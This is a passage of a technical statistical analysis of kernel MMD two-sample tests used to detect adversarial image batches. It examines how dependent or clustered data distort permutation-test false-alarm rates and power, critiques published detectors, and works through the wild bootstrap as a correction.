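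The variable $z_j$ now has variance $1+D_j$, but the estimate still subtracts 2, so the limit has mean $\sum_j\lambda_j(D_j-1)$. This mean is positive if siblings resemble each other, and the limit's spread grows too. The $z_j$ of different features can also become dependent, since one feature of an image may be correlated with another feature of its sibling. Chwialkowski and colleagues describe the limit for time series as an infinite weighted sum of dependent chi-squared variables.

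### The shift caused by clusters

For clusters, the mean of the estimate has an exact formula at any batch size. For a kernel with $k(a,a)=1$, such as the Gaussian, the average centred similarity of an item to itself is $1-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2$, the spread of the clean data. Let $r$ be the average centred similarity of two siblings divided by this spread, so $r$ is 1 for exact copies and 0 for unrelated items.

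1. The average within the reference sample has expectation zero, because its items are independent.
2. The average across the samples has expectation zero, because the reference sample is independent of the batch.
3. Within the batch, each item has $m-1$ partners, of which $s-1$ are siblings. A pair of siblings contributes $r(1-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2)$ on average and any other pair contributes zero.

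Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = r\,\big(1-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2\big)\,\frac{s-1}{m-1}$$

A small case confirms the formula. Let the inputs be 0 or 1 with equal probability and let the kernel be $2^{-|a-b|}$, as in the earlier toy example. Two independent draws have an average similarity of 0.75, so the spread is 0.25. A batch of four consists of two independent draws, each submitted twice. Of its 12 ordered pairs, 4 are copies with similarity 1 and 8 are independent pairs with an average similarity of 0.75, so the overall average is 0.8333. The expected estimate is 0.8333 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.0833, and the formula also gives 1 × 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.0833.

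A larger batch makes this shift smaller, roughly in proportion to $1/m$. But the scatter of the estimate for IID data also shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Since each $z_j^2$ has variance 8 under IID sampling, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{8\sum_j\lambda_j^2}\,/\,m$. The weights $\lambda_j$ add up to the spread, so

$$\frac{\text{shift}}{\text{IID standard deviation}} \approx r(s-1)\sqrt{\frac{d}{8}}, \qquad d = \frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

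The number $d$ measures how many features the kernel effectively uses. If the kernel gives equal weight to ten features and none to the rest, $d$ is 10. The batch size cancels, so collecting more clusters of the same size does not fix the problem. If the clusters grow along with the batch, the problem gets worse. When all $m$ items come from one photograph, $s=m$ and the shift is $r(1-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2)$, which does not shrink as $m$ grows.

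### What shuffling does to the clusters

The permutation test can correct for such a shift only if the shuffled values contain it too, and they do not. When the unbiased estimate is averaged over all possible shuffles, each of its three averages becomes $\bar K$, the average similarity over all pairs in the pool. The result is exactly $\bar K+\bar K-2\bar K=0$ for any data, dependent or not.

The sum is zero because shuffling splits up the clusters. Before shuffling, all siblings are in the batch, and their similarity raises the estimate. After a shuffle with equal sample sizes, two siblings are on the same side about half the time. The rest of the time they are on opposite sides, and their similarity lowers the estimate by about as much. A cluster of four siblings stays together in only about one shuffle in eight.

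The siblings slightly increase the scatter of the shuffled values, but with 500 items in each sample and clusters of four, sibling pairs make up only 0.15% of the pairs in the pool. The shuffled values are therefore distributed much as they would be for IID data, and the threshold is too low for the actual statistic, which has a higher mean and a larger spread. Shuffling the batch before the test would not help, because the MMD ignores the order of the items. The biased estimate has the same problem because it adds nearly the same constant to the actual and the shuffled values.

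Replacing the shuffles with a formula would not help either. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* describes several approximations, including one that fits a gamma distribution, but they approximate the statistic's limiting distribution for IID samples. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) avoids shuffling by changing the statistic, but it also assumes IID samples.

### How often the test rejects

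The simplest case is a test that compares the means of a single feature. Suppose each sample has 500 items, the feature has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the batch consists of 125 clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.9 between items in the same cluster. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, so the batch's 500 items give an estimate of the mean about as precise as 135 independent items would.

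Shuffling treats all 1,000 items as unrelated, so it gives the difference of means a variance of $\sigma^2(1/500+1/500)=0.0040\,\sigma^2$, or a standard deviation of $0.0632\,\sigma$. A two-sided test at level 0.05 then rejects if the difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.0632σ = 0.124σ in either direction. The true variance is $\sigma^2(1/500+3.7/500)=0.0094\,\sigma^2$, a standard deviation of $0.0970\,\sigma$. The threshold is therefore only 0.124/0.0970 = 1.28 true standard deviations from zero. A normal variable lies further out than that 20% of the time, so the false alarm rate is four times the nominal 5%.

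The same calculation for other clusters, with equal sample sizes and a normal approximation throughout, gives these false-alarm rates:

| Cluster size $s$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 38% |
| 20 | 16% | 41% | 53% |

The false-alarm rate depends only on the product $(s-1)r$, so ten loosely related items can raise it as much as two near-copies. If the dependence is negative, the threshold is too high instead. In the extreme case, the batch's feature values always add up to zero, the design effect is 0, and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.6%.

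A larger reference sample increases the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 clean images and the same batch of 500, the rate rises from 20% to 30%. Shuffling correctly estimates the part of the variance that comes from the reference sample, but as the sample grows, that part shrinks and nearly all the remaining variance comes from the clustered batch.

A kernel test can also do much worse than a test of one mean, because it adds up the excess from many features. Suppose the samples are equal in size, clusters have four members, and the kernel gives equal weight to $d$ independent normal features, each with a correlation of $r=0.9$ between siblings. Before centring, the actual statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, stretched by a factor of 4.7/2 compared with the shuffled values. The false-alarm rate is then 20% with one feature, 28% with two, 65% with ten and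 99% with fifty. Even at $r=0.1$, the rate rises from 7% with one feature to 19% with fifty. Real kernels weight their features unequally, and siblings resemble each other more in some features than in others, so these figures only indicate how the error grows.

### Simulations with time series

While developing the wild bootstrap as a remedy, Chwialkowski and colleagues measured the permutation test's error on two kinds of simulated series. In both, the two samples had the same marginal distribution, so every rejection was a false alarm.

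Their first series came from a Gibbs sampler, which draws from a distribution by updating one coordinate at a time, with each new value depending on the current values of the others. Users of such samplers can test whether the output has settled to the intended distribution by comparing it with a benchmark sample. The target was a two-dimensional normal distribution with variance 15.5 in each coordinate and covariance 14.5. Each sample had 500 points, one for each pass through both coordinates, and the test used a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1.7.

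The second series consisted of synthetic sounds at the pitch of treble C. Each observation was one period of the sound, recorded as 20 audio samples. The waveform changed slowly from one period to the next. The two samples compared were independent recordings of the same process. All rates are averages over at least 200 trials at level 0.05.

| Samples compared | Sample sizes | Rejections by the permutation test |
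|---|---|---|
| IID and IID | 500 and 500 | 4.0% |
| IID and Gibbs | 500 and 500 | 52.8% |
| Gibbs and Gibbs | 500 and 500 | 68.0% |
| Sound and sound | 300 and 200 | 97.0% |
| Sound and sound | 600 and 400 | 96.5% |
| Sound and sound | 900 and 600 | 99.5% |

The test works correctly on the IID row, which is a control. The sound rows support the calculation that more data of the same kind do not help. When Chwialkowski and colleagues gave the two sounds different timbres, the permutation test rejected every time, but this result is almost uninformative because the test also rejects at least 96% of the time when the sounds are identical.

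The design effect explains most of the error in the Gibbs experiment. The two coordinates have a correlation of 14.5/15.5, so each coordinate has a correlation of $(14.5/15.5)^2=0.875$ with its value one pass earlier. Summing the correlations at all lags gives a design effect of $(1+0.875)/(1-0.875)=15$, the same as for clusters of fifteen exact copies. With this design effect, a test of a single coordinate's mean would reject 49% of the time if one sample is a Gibbs chain and 61% if both are. The measured rates are a little higher, at 53% and 68%.

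For the sounds, the process behind the waveform has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring periods, which implies a design effect of roughly 9 in both samples. A test on one feature would then have a false-alarm rate of 51%, and a test on six equally weighted features would have a rate of 97%. The kernel compared vectors of 20 numbers, so an effective number of six features is plausible.

Gao and colleagues rely on this paper for their claim that dependence raises the type I error of an MMD-based detector. The paper supports the claim for a dependent sample whose items all stay on one side of the comparison. Its simulations did not involve images or attacks. The size of the error for a particular batch depends on the batch's cluster sizes, its correlations and the kernel.

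### Near-copies on both sides of a data split

These calculations assume that the defender chose the kernel before seeing the batch. Gao and colleagues tune theirs on part of the batch. They split both the reference sample and the batch into training and test parts. On the training parts, they adjust the kernel to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, which makes the test more powerful. They then run the test only on the test parts.

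This procedure is safe with IID data because the training parts carry no information about which items are in the test parts, so the kernel is effectively chosen independently of the test data. Tuning and testing on the same items would be unsafe, because a flexible kernel can pick up accidental differences between two samples from the same distribution, and the test would then detect those differences.

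This danger returns when the batch contains siblings. If a batch of 500 consists of clusters of four and a defender randomly splits it in half, about 88% of the items in the test half have at least one sibling in the training half. Suppose the training half happens to contain more photographs of red cars than the reference sample. A kernel tuned on that half may weight redness heavily. The test half is also more likely than the reference sample to have an excess of red cars, because it contains other shots of the same cars. This would not be the case if the photographs were independent.

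A simplified example separates this error from the one caused by shuffling. The batch consists of sibling pairs, and the split puts one member of each pair in the training half and the other in the test half. No two items in the test half are siblings, so the test half on its own is IID, and a permutation test with a fixed kernel would keep its level. Each item has $d$ independent normal features, with a correlation of 0.9 between siblings. The defender "trains" by finding the direction in which the means of the two training halves differ most, then tests for a difference of means in that direction.

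The means of the batch's training and test halves have a correlation of 0.9. In the chosen direction, the expected difference in the test halves is therefore about $0.9\sqrt d/2$ standard deviations instead of zero. With one feature there is no direction to choose, so the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. With 16 features the shift is about 1.8 standard deviations and the rate is about 42%, and with 100 features the rate is over 99%. Without the correlation between siblings, the rate would be 5% in every case.

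It is uncertain how much this affects the detector of Gao and colleagues, but two details suggest a small effect in their experiments. First, their tuning changes only three numbers, two bandwidths and a mixing weight, so it has little capacity to memorise particular photographs. The deep-kernel test they use as a baseline trains a neural network and has far more. Second, their set with four Square versions of each image is large compared with the 500 images used for training. They chose test subsets that were disjoint from the training images, but don't mention keeping all versions of an image on the same side of the split. If the set has 36,000 items, though, only about 4% of the test items would have a sibling among the 500 training images. For a defender who has to split a single incoming batch, the share would be closer to the 88%.

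A defender who can tell which inputs share a source image could keep them together by splitting the data by source. But the test part would then contain whole clusters of dependent inputs, so shuffling it would again set the threshold too low.

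## When dependence causes false alarms and when it changes only power

Gao and colleagues write that the MMD detectors of 2017 were not only weak but also "invalid detection methods", because adversarial data may be dependent. Five years later, Zhou and colleagues calibrate their detector with a permutation test and prove that its false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level. Both positions are right, because they concern different null hypotheses.

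### The charge of invalidity

Gao and colleagues' third objection to the earlier tests is that unknown attacks may produce dependent batches and so raise the type I error above the significance level. They add that if this error is very high, the test rejects even when both samples come from the same distribution, so its rejections are meaningless.

The charge does not hold if the only dependent batches are adversarial. A type I error can occur only when the null hypothesis is true, and Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the incoming data are IID draws from the clean distribution $P$. They want the test to accept such data with probability $1-\alpha$ and to reject data from an attacker, independent or not, with probability near 1. Rejecting a dependent adversarial batch is therefore a detection, even if the near-copies in the batch contributed more to the rejection than the perturbations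 did.

In their own results on clean images, the ordinary MMD test with a Gaussian kernel had no excess of false alarms. It rejected 1.5% of the time on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

Gao and colleagues' intended application offers a better argument for the concern about validity. A company hires annotators to photograph and label conditions in a factory, a competitor bribes some of them to slip in adversarial images, and the company tests each annotator's data to find the reliable annotators. An honest annotator may well send twenty shots of the same machine. That batch is clean but clustered, so a permutation test could wrongly flag it as adversarial. Gao and colleagues do not make this argument, since they assume that clean data are IID, but the concern is justified here.

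When a permutation test rejects, it supports only the conclusion that the pooled sample is not exchangeable. This is weaker than what an operator would like to conclude, that the distribution of single inputs has changed, because unaltered near-copies are enough to break exchangeability.

### The guarantee for clean batches

The theorem of Zhou and colleagues relies on the exchangeability argument for permutation tests. It makes no assumption about attacks, because the calculation includes no adversarial input. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can make his own batches as dependent as he likes without changing the false-alarm rate on other people's IID batches.

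With the 100 shuffles they use, the test rejects only if the actual statistic is among the top 5 of 101 values, so the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 4.95%. To check this limit, they split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and drew the reference sample from one half and the batch from the other. At a batch size of 50, the seven detectors rejected between 3.0% and 6.0% of clean batches over 1,000 repetitions. Sampling error alone would give each measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. These results agree with the theorem for images that are close to independent, the case it covers.

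The theorem is worded more broadly than its proof supports. It is stated for a batch that "consists of clean data", but the proof derives exchangeability from the two samples having the same distribution, a step that also requires independence. For example, fifty copies of one clean photograph are clean data, but the theorem's guarantee does not hold for them.

The detector must also treat both samples alike. Zhou and colleagues' detector weights its two component statistics by a covariance matrix estimated from clean images, and the proof requires those images to be independent of the samples under test. Estimating the matrix from the reference sample would void the exact guarantee.

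Gao and colleagues found that two other detectors, built on features from earlier work, rejected clean images far more than 5% of the time. They blame the features' sensitivity to small perturbations. If they calibrated these detectors by permutation too, sensitivity cannot be the cause, because applying a fixed function to IID images gives IID features, however sensitive the function is. One of the two feature sets, local intrinsic dimensionality, describes each image by its distances to neighbouring images. If the neighbours come from the same sample, the features within that sample become dependent even though the images are independent. This may explain the false alarms, but their paper does not give enough detail to confirm it.

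### Null hypotheses that allow dependence

| Null hypothesis | Example | Does a permutation test keep its level? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sample and batch are IID from $P$ | Unrelated uploads | Yes |
| Each item in the batch has distribution $P$, but the items may be dependent | Video frames, one user's session, repeated uploads | Not in general |
| Two adversarial sets share a distribution, but each may have its own internal dependence | Comparing two suspected attacks | Not in general |

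Under the first null hypothesis, dependence among an attacker's samples affects only the test's power. Under the second, dependence can make the test invalid, even without an attacker.

Repeated uploads form clusters, which raise the false-alarm rate as already calculated. A user's session can also be dependent without near-copies. Suppose the reference sample is IID, but each user's camera adds a slight tint that gives a feature a correlation of 0.02 between any two pictures from the same user. A permutation test on that feature rejects 11% of clean sessions with 50 items in each sample, and 42% with 500. Unlike the error from clusters of fixed size, this error grows with the batch size, because every picture in the session shares the tint.

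Whether these rejections are mistakes depends on how the defender frames the problem. Averaged over users, each picture has distribution $P$, so the rejections are false alarms. For one particular user, the pictures come from a slightly tinted distribution that differs from $P$, so the rejections are correct. They are still of little use to the operator, because the test was meant to find attacks.

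Zhou and colleagues report one experiment with strongly dependent clean data. They attacked 65 videos from UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, and compared 40-frame clips. The test detected 81.5% of the attacks and never rejected when both clips were clean. The clean result depends on how they paired the clips, and they do not state whether both clips in a pair came from the same video, so it does not establish that correlated frames do no harm.

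If the clips came from different videos, false alarms should have been common. When a feature has a correlation of 0.9 between frames of the same video, the 40 frames in each clip sit close to that video's average, and the two averages usually differ by much more than the frames within a clip do. A permutation test on this feature alone would reject the null hypothesis for about 92% of such pairs.

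If the frames came from the same video, they would also resemble each other across the two samples, and the test could easily reject less than 5% of the time. The observed rate of 0.0% fits this better than a true rate of 5%, at which the chance of no rejections in 65 independent pairs would be 3.6%. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the reference frames came from other videos, as a defender's would in deployment.

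### Comparing two adversarial sets

An analyst might compare two adversarial sets to find out whether the same method produced them. Both samples can then be dependent while the null hypothesis is true.

Suppose two attackers each draw one random perturbation from the same distribution and add it to all their images. Averaged over the possible draws, single images from the two sets have the same distribution. But within each set, the values of a given pixel in any two images have a correlation of about 0.016. For a single feature with this correlation, if the shared part is treated as normally distributed, a permutation test rejects 14% of the time with 50 images in each set and 51% of the time with 500. If both attackers use the same perturbation, it shifts both sets equally, and the rate returns to 5%.

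The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how the dependent items fall into the two samples. Dependence inflates the difference between the samples if it links items only within the same sample, but not if it is as likely to link items across the samples as within them.

### The reported false alarms on adversarial data

Gao and colleagues present their own simulations as evidence that the permutation test fails on adversarial data. They plot the type I error of an MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel "within" each of two dependent sets. Non-IID (a) contains FGSM examples made from training images, and Non-IID (b) contains four Square versions of each test image. The error is above 0.05 on both sets and returns to normal with the wild bootstrap. "Within" most naturally means that both samples came from the same adversarial set, since comparing adversarial images with clean ones would measure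 power.

If they drew the two samples at random from one set, the excess is puzzling. Call the set a pool of $N$ images $z_1,\dots,z_N$, and regard it as fixed. Put the pool in a uniformly random order $\tau$, take the first $n$ images as one sample and the next $m$ as the other:

$$Z = \big(z_{\tau(1)},\dots,z_{\tau(n)},\,z_{\tau(n+1)},\dots,z_{\tau(n+m)}\big)$$

Reordering the positions in $Z$ turns one uniformly random order into another, so the distribution of $Z$ stays the same. $Z$ is exchangeable given the pool, and therefore

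$$\Pr(\text{reject}\mid z_1,\dots,z_N)\le\alpha$$

for every possible pool. The dependence among the $z_i$ never enters, because all the randomness comes from the draw. The pool could even consist of one photograph 36,000 times over. All the statistics would then be tied and the test would never reject.

In Non-IID (b), the effects of siblings cancel out. Two samples of 500 images, drawn from a pool of 36,000 in clusters of four, together contain about 42 pairs of siblings on average. About 21 pairs lie within a sample and raise the MMD estimate, while about 21 lie across the samples and lower it.

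The argument still holds when the kernel is tuned, provided that the training subsets are also random. Given those subsets, the remaining images still fall into the two test samples at random. Gao and colleagues describe a general protocol that trains a kernel 20 times and tests each trained kernel on 100 random subsets. If the true rate of false alarms is 5%, the rate measured over 2,000 such draws should nearly always lie between 4% and 6%.

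It is unclear whether they drew the samples for these plots this way. They specify two random disjoint subsets for measuring dependence and random test subsets for their experiments in general, but they do not describe the sampling for these plots. The instructions for the released code, for which Liu, Niu and Sugiyama are among the listed contacts, do not settle the question either.

Several procedures would give different results on Non-IID (b):

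- If the four versions of an image sit next to each other in a file and each sample is a consecutive block of 500, whole clusters stay together. With a correlation of 0.9 between siblings, a test on a single feature would reject 31% of the time.
- If one sample comes from the first Square run and the other from the second run on the same images, all the siblings lie across the samples, and the rate falls below 5%.
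- If one sample is a random draw from the pool and the other consists of unrelated images with the same distribution, the siblings no longer cancel. But there are so few of them in a random draw of 500 that the rate rises only to between 5% and 6%, even with fifty equally weighted features.

Consecutive blocks could therefore explain the excess on this set, but not on Non-IID (a). Suppose the training images are IID and the training procedure shuffles them, so that an image's position in the file has no systematic effect on training. Swapping two training images then leaves the joint distribution of images and classifier unchanged. The adversarial examples made from these images are therefore exchangeable, even though they are dependent, and a permutation test keeps its level for any choice of samples that does not depend on the images' content.

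The excess on Non-IID (a) must then have another cause, such as a kernel tuned on the test images, a systematic difference between the files the samples came from, or an implementation error. The wild bootstrap removes the excess, but any high enough threshold would do the same, so this does not identify the cause. The plots are therefore not good evidence that dependence among adversarial images invalidates the permutation test. A rerun with documented random draws could show whether the excess persists.

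### The estimate when the distributions differ

For an attacker's batch and IID clean traffic, what remains is the effect on power. When $P\ne Q$, most of the noise in the MMD estimate comes from one number per image. Define

$$w(a)=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,x)-\mathbb{E}\,k(a,y)$$

with $x$ drawn from $P$ and $y$ from $Q$. Statisticians call $w$ the witness function. It is high for images that resemble clean data more than adversarial data, and the squared MMD is exactly the difference between its means, $\mathbb{E}\,w(x)-\mathbb{E}\,w(y)$. For large samples, the error of the estimate is about twice the error in the corresponding difference of sample means:

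$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2-\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx 2\big[\bar w_X-\mathbb{E}\,w(x)\big]-2\big[\bar w_Y-\mathbb{E}\,w(y)\big]$$

Let $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ be the variances of $w$ for clean and adversarial images. If the batch is a stationary sequence, the variance of $\bar w_Y$ is $D\sigma_Q^2/m$, where the design effect

$$D=1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\mathrm{Corr}\big(w(y_1),w(y_{1+k})\big)$$

adds up the correlations at all distances in the sequence. For clusters of $s$ items it is again $1+(s-1)r$, with $r$ now the correlation of the witness values of two siblings. With an IID reference sample of the same size, $n=m$, it follows that

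$$\sqrt m\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2-\mathrm{MMD}^2\big)\to\mathcal N\big(0,\;4\sigma_P^2+4D\sigma_Q^2\big)$$

Gao and colleagues prove this normal law for their semantic kernel, but they write the variance as $C_1^2\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1^2=4(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2)$ is the variance for independent items. The constant $C_1$ absorbs the whole sum of covariances. In the notation used here,

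$$C_1^2=\frac{\sigma_P^2+D\,\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2}$$

$C_1$ is 1 for an independent batch, larger if the witness values of related items move together, and smaller if they offset each other.

The proof assumes that the batch is absolutely regular, a stronger form of mixing, and that the dependence fades fast enough for the covariances to have a finite sum. Bursts of limited length meet these conditions, but a single random perturbation shared by the whole batch does not. In that case the law applies only with the perturbation held fixed, which makes $C_1=1$.

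### From the normal law to power

Let $t$ be the threshold for $m\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2$. The probability of rejection is then approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt m\,\mathrm{MMD}^2-t/\sqrt m}{C_1\,\sigma_1}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Since $C_1$ divides the whole expression, positive dependence pulls the rejection rate towards 50% if the threshold stays the same. An attack that the test would usually catch becomes harder to detect, and an attack that it would usually miss becomes easier to detect. Take clusters of four with $r=0.9$, so that $D=3.7$, and let $\sigma_P=\sigma_Q$. Then $C_1=1.53$, and a detection rate of 90% for independent items falls to 80%, while one of 20% rises to 29%.

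The effective sample size of the batch is $m/D$, which is 135 for 500 items in such clusters. It soon levels off as the attacker adds versions of the same photographs, because it approaches the number of photographs divided by $r$. With ten photographs and 50 versions of each, $D$ is 45 and the effective size is 11, and it would not rise above 11 however many versions the attacker sent.

The rejection rate depends on both the noise in the estimate and the test's threshold. The effective size of 135 describes only the noise, and the permutation test sets its threshold as if all 500 items were independent, so a defender should not use the power for 135 independent items. The table shows this for a two-sided test on the mean of a single feature, with 500 items in each sample and the same clusters. The attack shifts the feature's mean by the stated fraction of its standard deviation. The last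 column uses a threshold raised to match the clustered batch's true variance.

| Shift | Independent items, permutation threshold | Clustered items, permutation threshold | Clustered items, corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 26% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 41% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| 0.30 | over 99% | 97% | 87% |

With the permutation threshold, clustering raises the rejection rate for shifts below about 0.12 and lowers it for larger ones. With a corrected threshold, clustering always lowers the rejection rate. The correction is necessary if clean batches are as clustered as the attacker's, because otherwise the defender would reject 20% of the clean batches. If clean traffic is IID and only attackers send near-copies, the false-alarm rate is 5%, as shown in the column for independent items. Correcting the threshold would then prevent no false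 alarms and would reduce detection by up to 24 percentage points at the shifts shown.

The 20% in the first row applies to a batch of near-copies with no adversarial shift. A rejection is a false alarm if honest users send such batches. If they never do, it points to something suspicious, perhaps the early queries of a black-box attack.

Negative dependence has the opposite effect for weak attacks, making them harder to detect. At the extreme, with a design effect of 0, the test rejects only 5% of the time under a shift of 0.05, compared with 12% for independent items.

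### Why kernel tests favour clusters more

The normal law leaves out a contribution that matters for weak attacks, the upward shift that siblings give to the expected estimate. The formula for clean clusters carries over, with $Q$ in place of $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\mathrm{MMD}^2+r_Q\,V_Q\,\frac{s-1}{m-1}$$

Here $V_Q$ is the spread of the adversarial distribution, and $r_Q$ is the average similarity of two siblings, centred at $\mu_Q$ and divided by $V_Q$. The extra term vanishes from the large-sample law because it shrinks like $1/m$, while the noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. But the permutation threshold also shrinks like $1/m$, so when the MMD is small, the extra term can determine whether the test rejects.

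When a kernel gives equal weight to ten independent features, and the batch consists of clusters of four with a sibling correlation of 0.9 in every feature, the extra term is about 1.6 times the permutation threshold before the attack shifts any mean. If the test detects an attack 80% of the time in an independent batch, it detects the same attack about 94% of the time in the clustered one. Correcting the threshold for the clusters lowers that rate to 37%. With such a kernel, near-copies help the attacker only if the defender had to raise the threshold because clean traffic is clustered.

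The detection rates that Gao and colleagues report on Non-IID (b) do not test these predictions, because the batches are nearly independent. A random batch of 500 from a pool of 36,000 images contains only about ten pairs of siblings, so the design effect is roughly 1.04. To isolate the effect of dependence, an experimenter could attack 500 images once each and 125 images four times each, with the same attack and budget, and compare the rejection rates at one fixed threshold.

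Dependence can also lead to a worse choice of kernel. Gao and colleagues tune the kernel to maximise $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma_1$ and leave out $C_1$ because it has an upper bound. However, $C_1$ can differ between kernels that share the same bound. If one kernel has a ratio of 1.0 with $C_1=2$ and another has 0.8 with $C_1=1$, the tuning picks the first. But the second is more powerful in large clustered batches, because dividing the ratios by $C_1$ gives 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

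## The wild bootstrap as a correction for dependence

A permutation test sets its threshold too low for a clustered batch because shuffling separates related items. The wild bootstrap keeps the items in order and multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights with mean zero. Items close together in the sequence get similar weights, which preserves the dependence between them. Repeating the reweighting many times shows how much the statistic would vary if the null hypothesis were true, and the test sets its threshold from that variation.

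### From sample means to kernel statistics

*The dependent wild bootstrap* (Shao, 2010) proposed correlated weights for time series, mainly to estimate the variance and distribution of a sample mean. That variance depends on the covariances at all distances in the series. Chwialkowski and colleagues point out that estimating these covariances one by one requires deciding how many to include. Correlated weights make the separate estimates unnecessary, but the user must make a corresponding choice about how quickly the correlation between weights fades.

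*Dependent wild bootstrap for degenerate U- and V-statistics* (Leucht and Neumann, 2013) extended the method to degenerate statistics that average a function over pairs of observations. A V-statistic includes pairs of an observation with itself, whereas a U-statistic leaves them out. With samples of equal size, the unbiased MMD estimate is nearly a U-statistic and the biased estimate is a V-statistic.

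In 2014, Chwialkowski and colleagues turned this into a family of kernel tests. They extended the theory to functions of more than two observations, which HSIC needs because it averages a function of four. For the MMD, they added a version for samples of different sizes. In the same year, Doukhan, Lang and colleagues proved that a similar bootstrap works for the empirical process, which measures the difference between a sample's distribution function and the true one. They assumed absolute regularity, the form of mixing that Gao and colleagues rely on.

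### Why correlated weights work

For large samples, the MMD statistic is a weighted sum of squares, one for each feature $\psi_j$ of the kernel. The batch contributes the scaled sum $B_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i\psi_j(y_i)$, whose variance is the design effect $D_j$. The wild bootstrap replaces it with

$$B_j^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i W_i\,\psi_j(y_i)$$

The weights $W_i$ do not depend on the data. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and two weights $k$ places apart have correlation $\rho_k=e^{-k/l}$, so the correlation decays more slowly when $l$ is larger.

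Under the null hypothesis $\psi_j(y_i)$ has mean zero, so the covariance of two weighted terms is the product of the two covariances, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_j^*) = \frac1m\sum_{i,i'}\rho_{|i-i'|}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\psi_j(y_i),\psi_j(y_{i'})\big)$$

This is the formula for $D_j$ with an extra factor $\rho$ in each term. If the dependence in the data fades over distances much shorter than $l$, then $\rho$ is close to 1 wherever the covariance is large, and the variance is close to $D_j$.

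If a batch of four items consists of two adjacent pairs of exact copies, the true variance of the scaled sum is 2. Independent weights give an expected variance of 1, the same as for four unrelated items. Weights with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours give an expected variance of $(4 + 4\times0.6)/4 = 1.6$.

The calculation so far averages over both data and weights, but a defender has only one batch and redraws only the weights. The variance of the reweighted sums then estimates $D_j$ from that batch. This estimate combines products of feature values at roughly $l$ different distances, so it is noisy unless the batch is much longer than $l$. The defender therefore needs an $l$ that is long compared with the range of the dependence but short compared with the batch.

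Matching one feature is not enough for a kernel test, since the features of related images may depend on each other. The wild bootstrap preserves this dependence because it uses the same weights for every feature. Leucht and Neumann proved that the whole weighted sum of squares has the right limiting distribution.

If the distributions differ, the scaled statistic $m\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2$ grows in proportion to $m$. The reweighted statistic grows more slowly, because weights with mean zero largely cancel the difference between the kernel means. The test's power therefore approaches 1 as the sample size grows.

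### The procedure

1. Compute the biased estimate of the squared MMD, and keep both samples in their original order.
2. For each sample, draw a series of weights. Start with a standard normal $W_0$ and continue with fresh standard normal numbers $\varepsilon_t$:

$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

3. Centre each series by subtracting its mean, $\tilde W_t = W_t-\bar W$.
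4. Compute the reweighted statistic

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W_i^X\tilde W_j^X k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W_i^Y\tilde W_j^Y k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W_i^X\tilde W_j^Y k(x_i,y_j)$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of reweighted values that are at least as large as the actual statistic.

The coefficients in step 2 keep the variance of every weight at 1. The centring in step 3 is needed because the raw kernel still contains the kernel mean $\mu_P$. Centring makes the weights sum to zero, which removes $\mu_P$, since $\sum_i\tilde W_i\,\varphi(y_i) = \sum_i\tilde W_i\,(\varphi(y_i)-\mu_P)$.

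The formula in step 4 is the squared length of the difference between two weighted averages of $\varphi$. One printed version of the 2014 paper has a minus sign before the second term and divides that term by $n^2$. Both must be misprints, because a squared length cannot have that form.

If the samples have equal size, a defender can instead pair the items and give $x_i$ and $y_i$ the same weight. The kernel mean then cancels in the difference $\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(y_i)$, so centring is optional.

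We can work through one round of the bootstrap by hand with the toy samples {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} and the kernel $2^{-|a-b|}$. With $l=1.96$, the recursion is $W_t = 0.6\,W_{t-1}+0.8\,\varepsilon_t$.

| | $W_0$ | $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\varepsilon_3$ | $W_1,W_2,W_3$ | Centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.9 | 1.0, 0.2, −0.6 | 0.8, 0, −0.8 |
| Batch | −1 | 0.25, 0.8, 0.45 | −0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | −0.6, 0.2, 0.4 |

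The weighted similarities add up to 0.96 within the reference sample, 0.40 within the batch and 0.06 across the two. The reweighted statistic is $(0.96+0.40-2\times0.06)/9 = 0.138$. This is smaller than the actual statistic of 1.052, where every weight equals 1, so this round does not count towards the p-value. The example shows only the arithmetic, since three items per sample are far too few for the theory to apply.

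### The conditions

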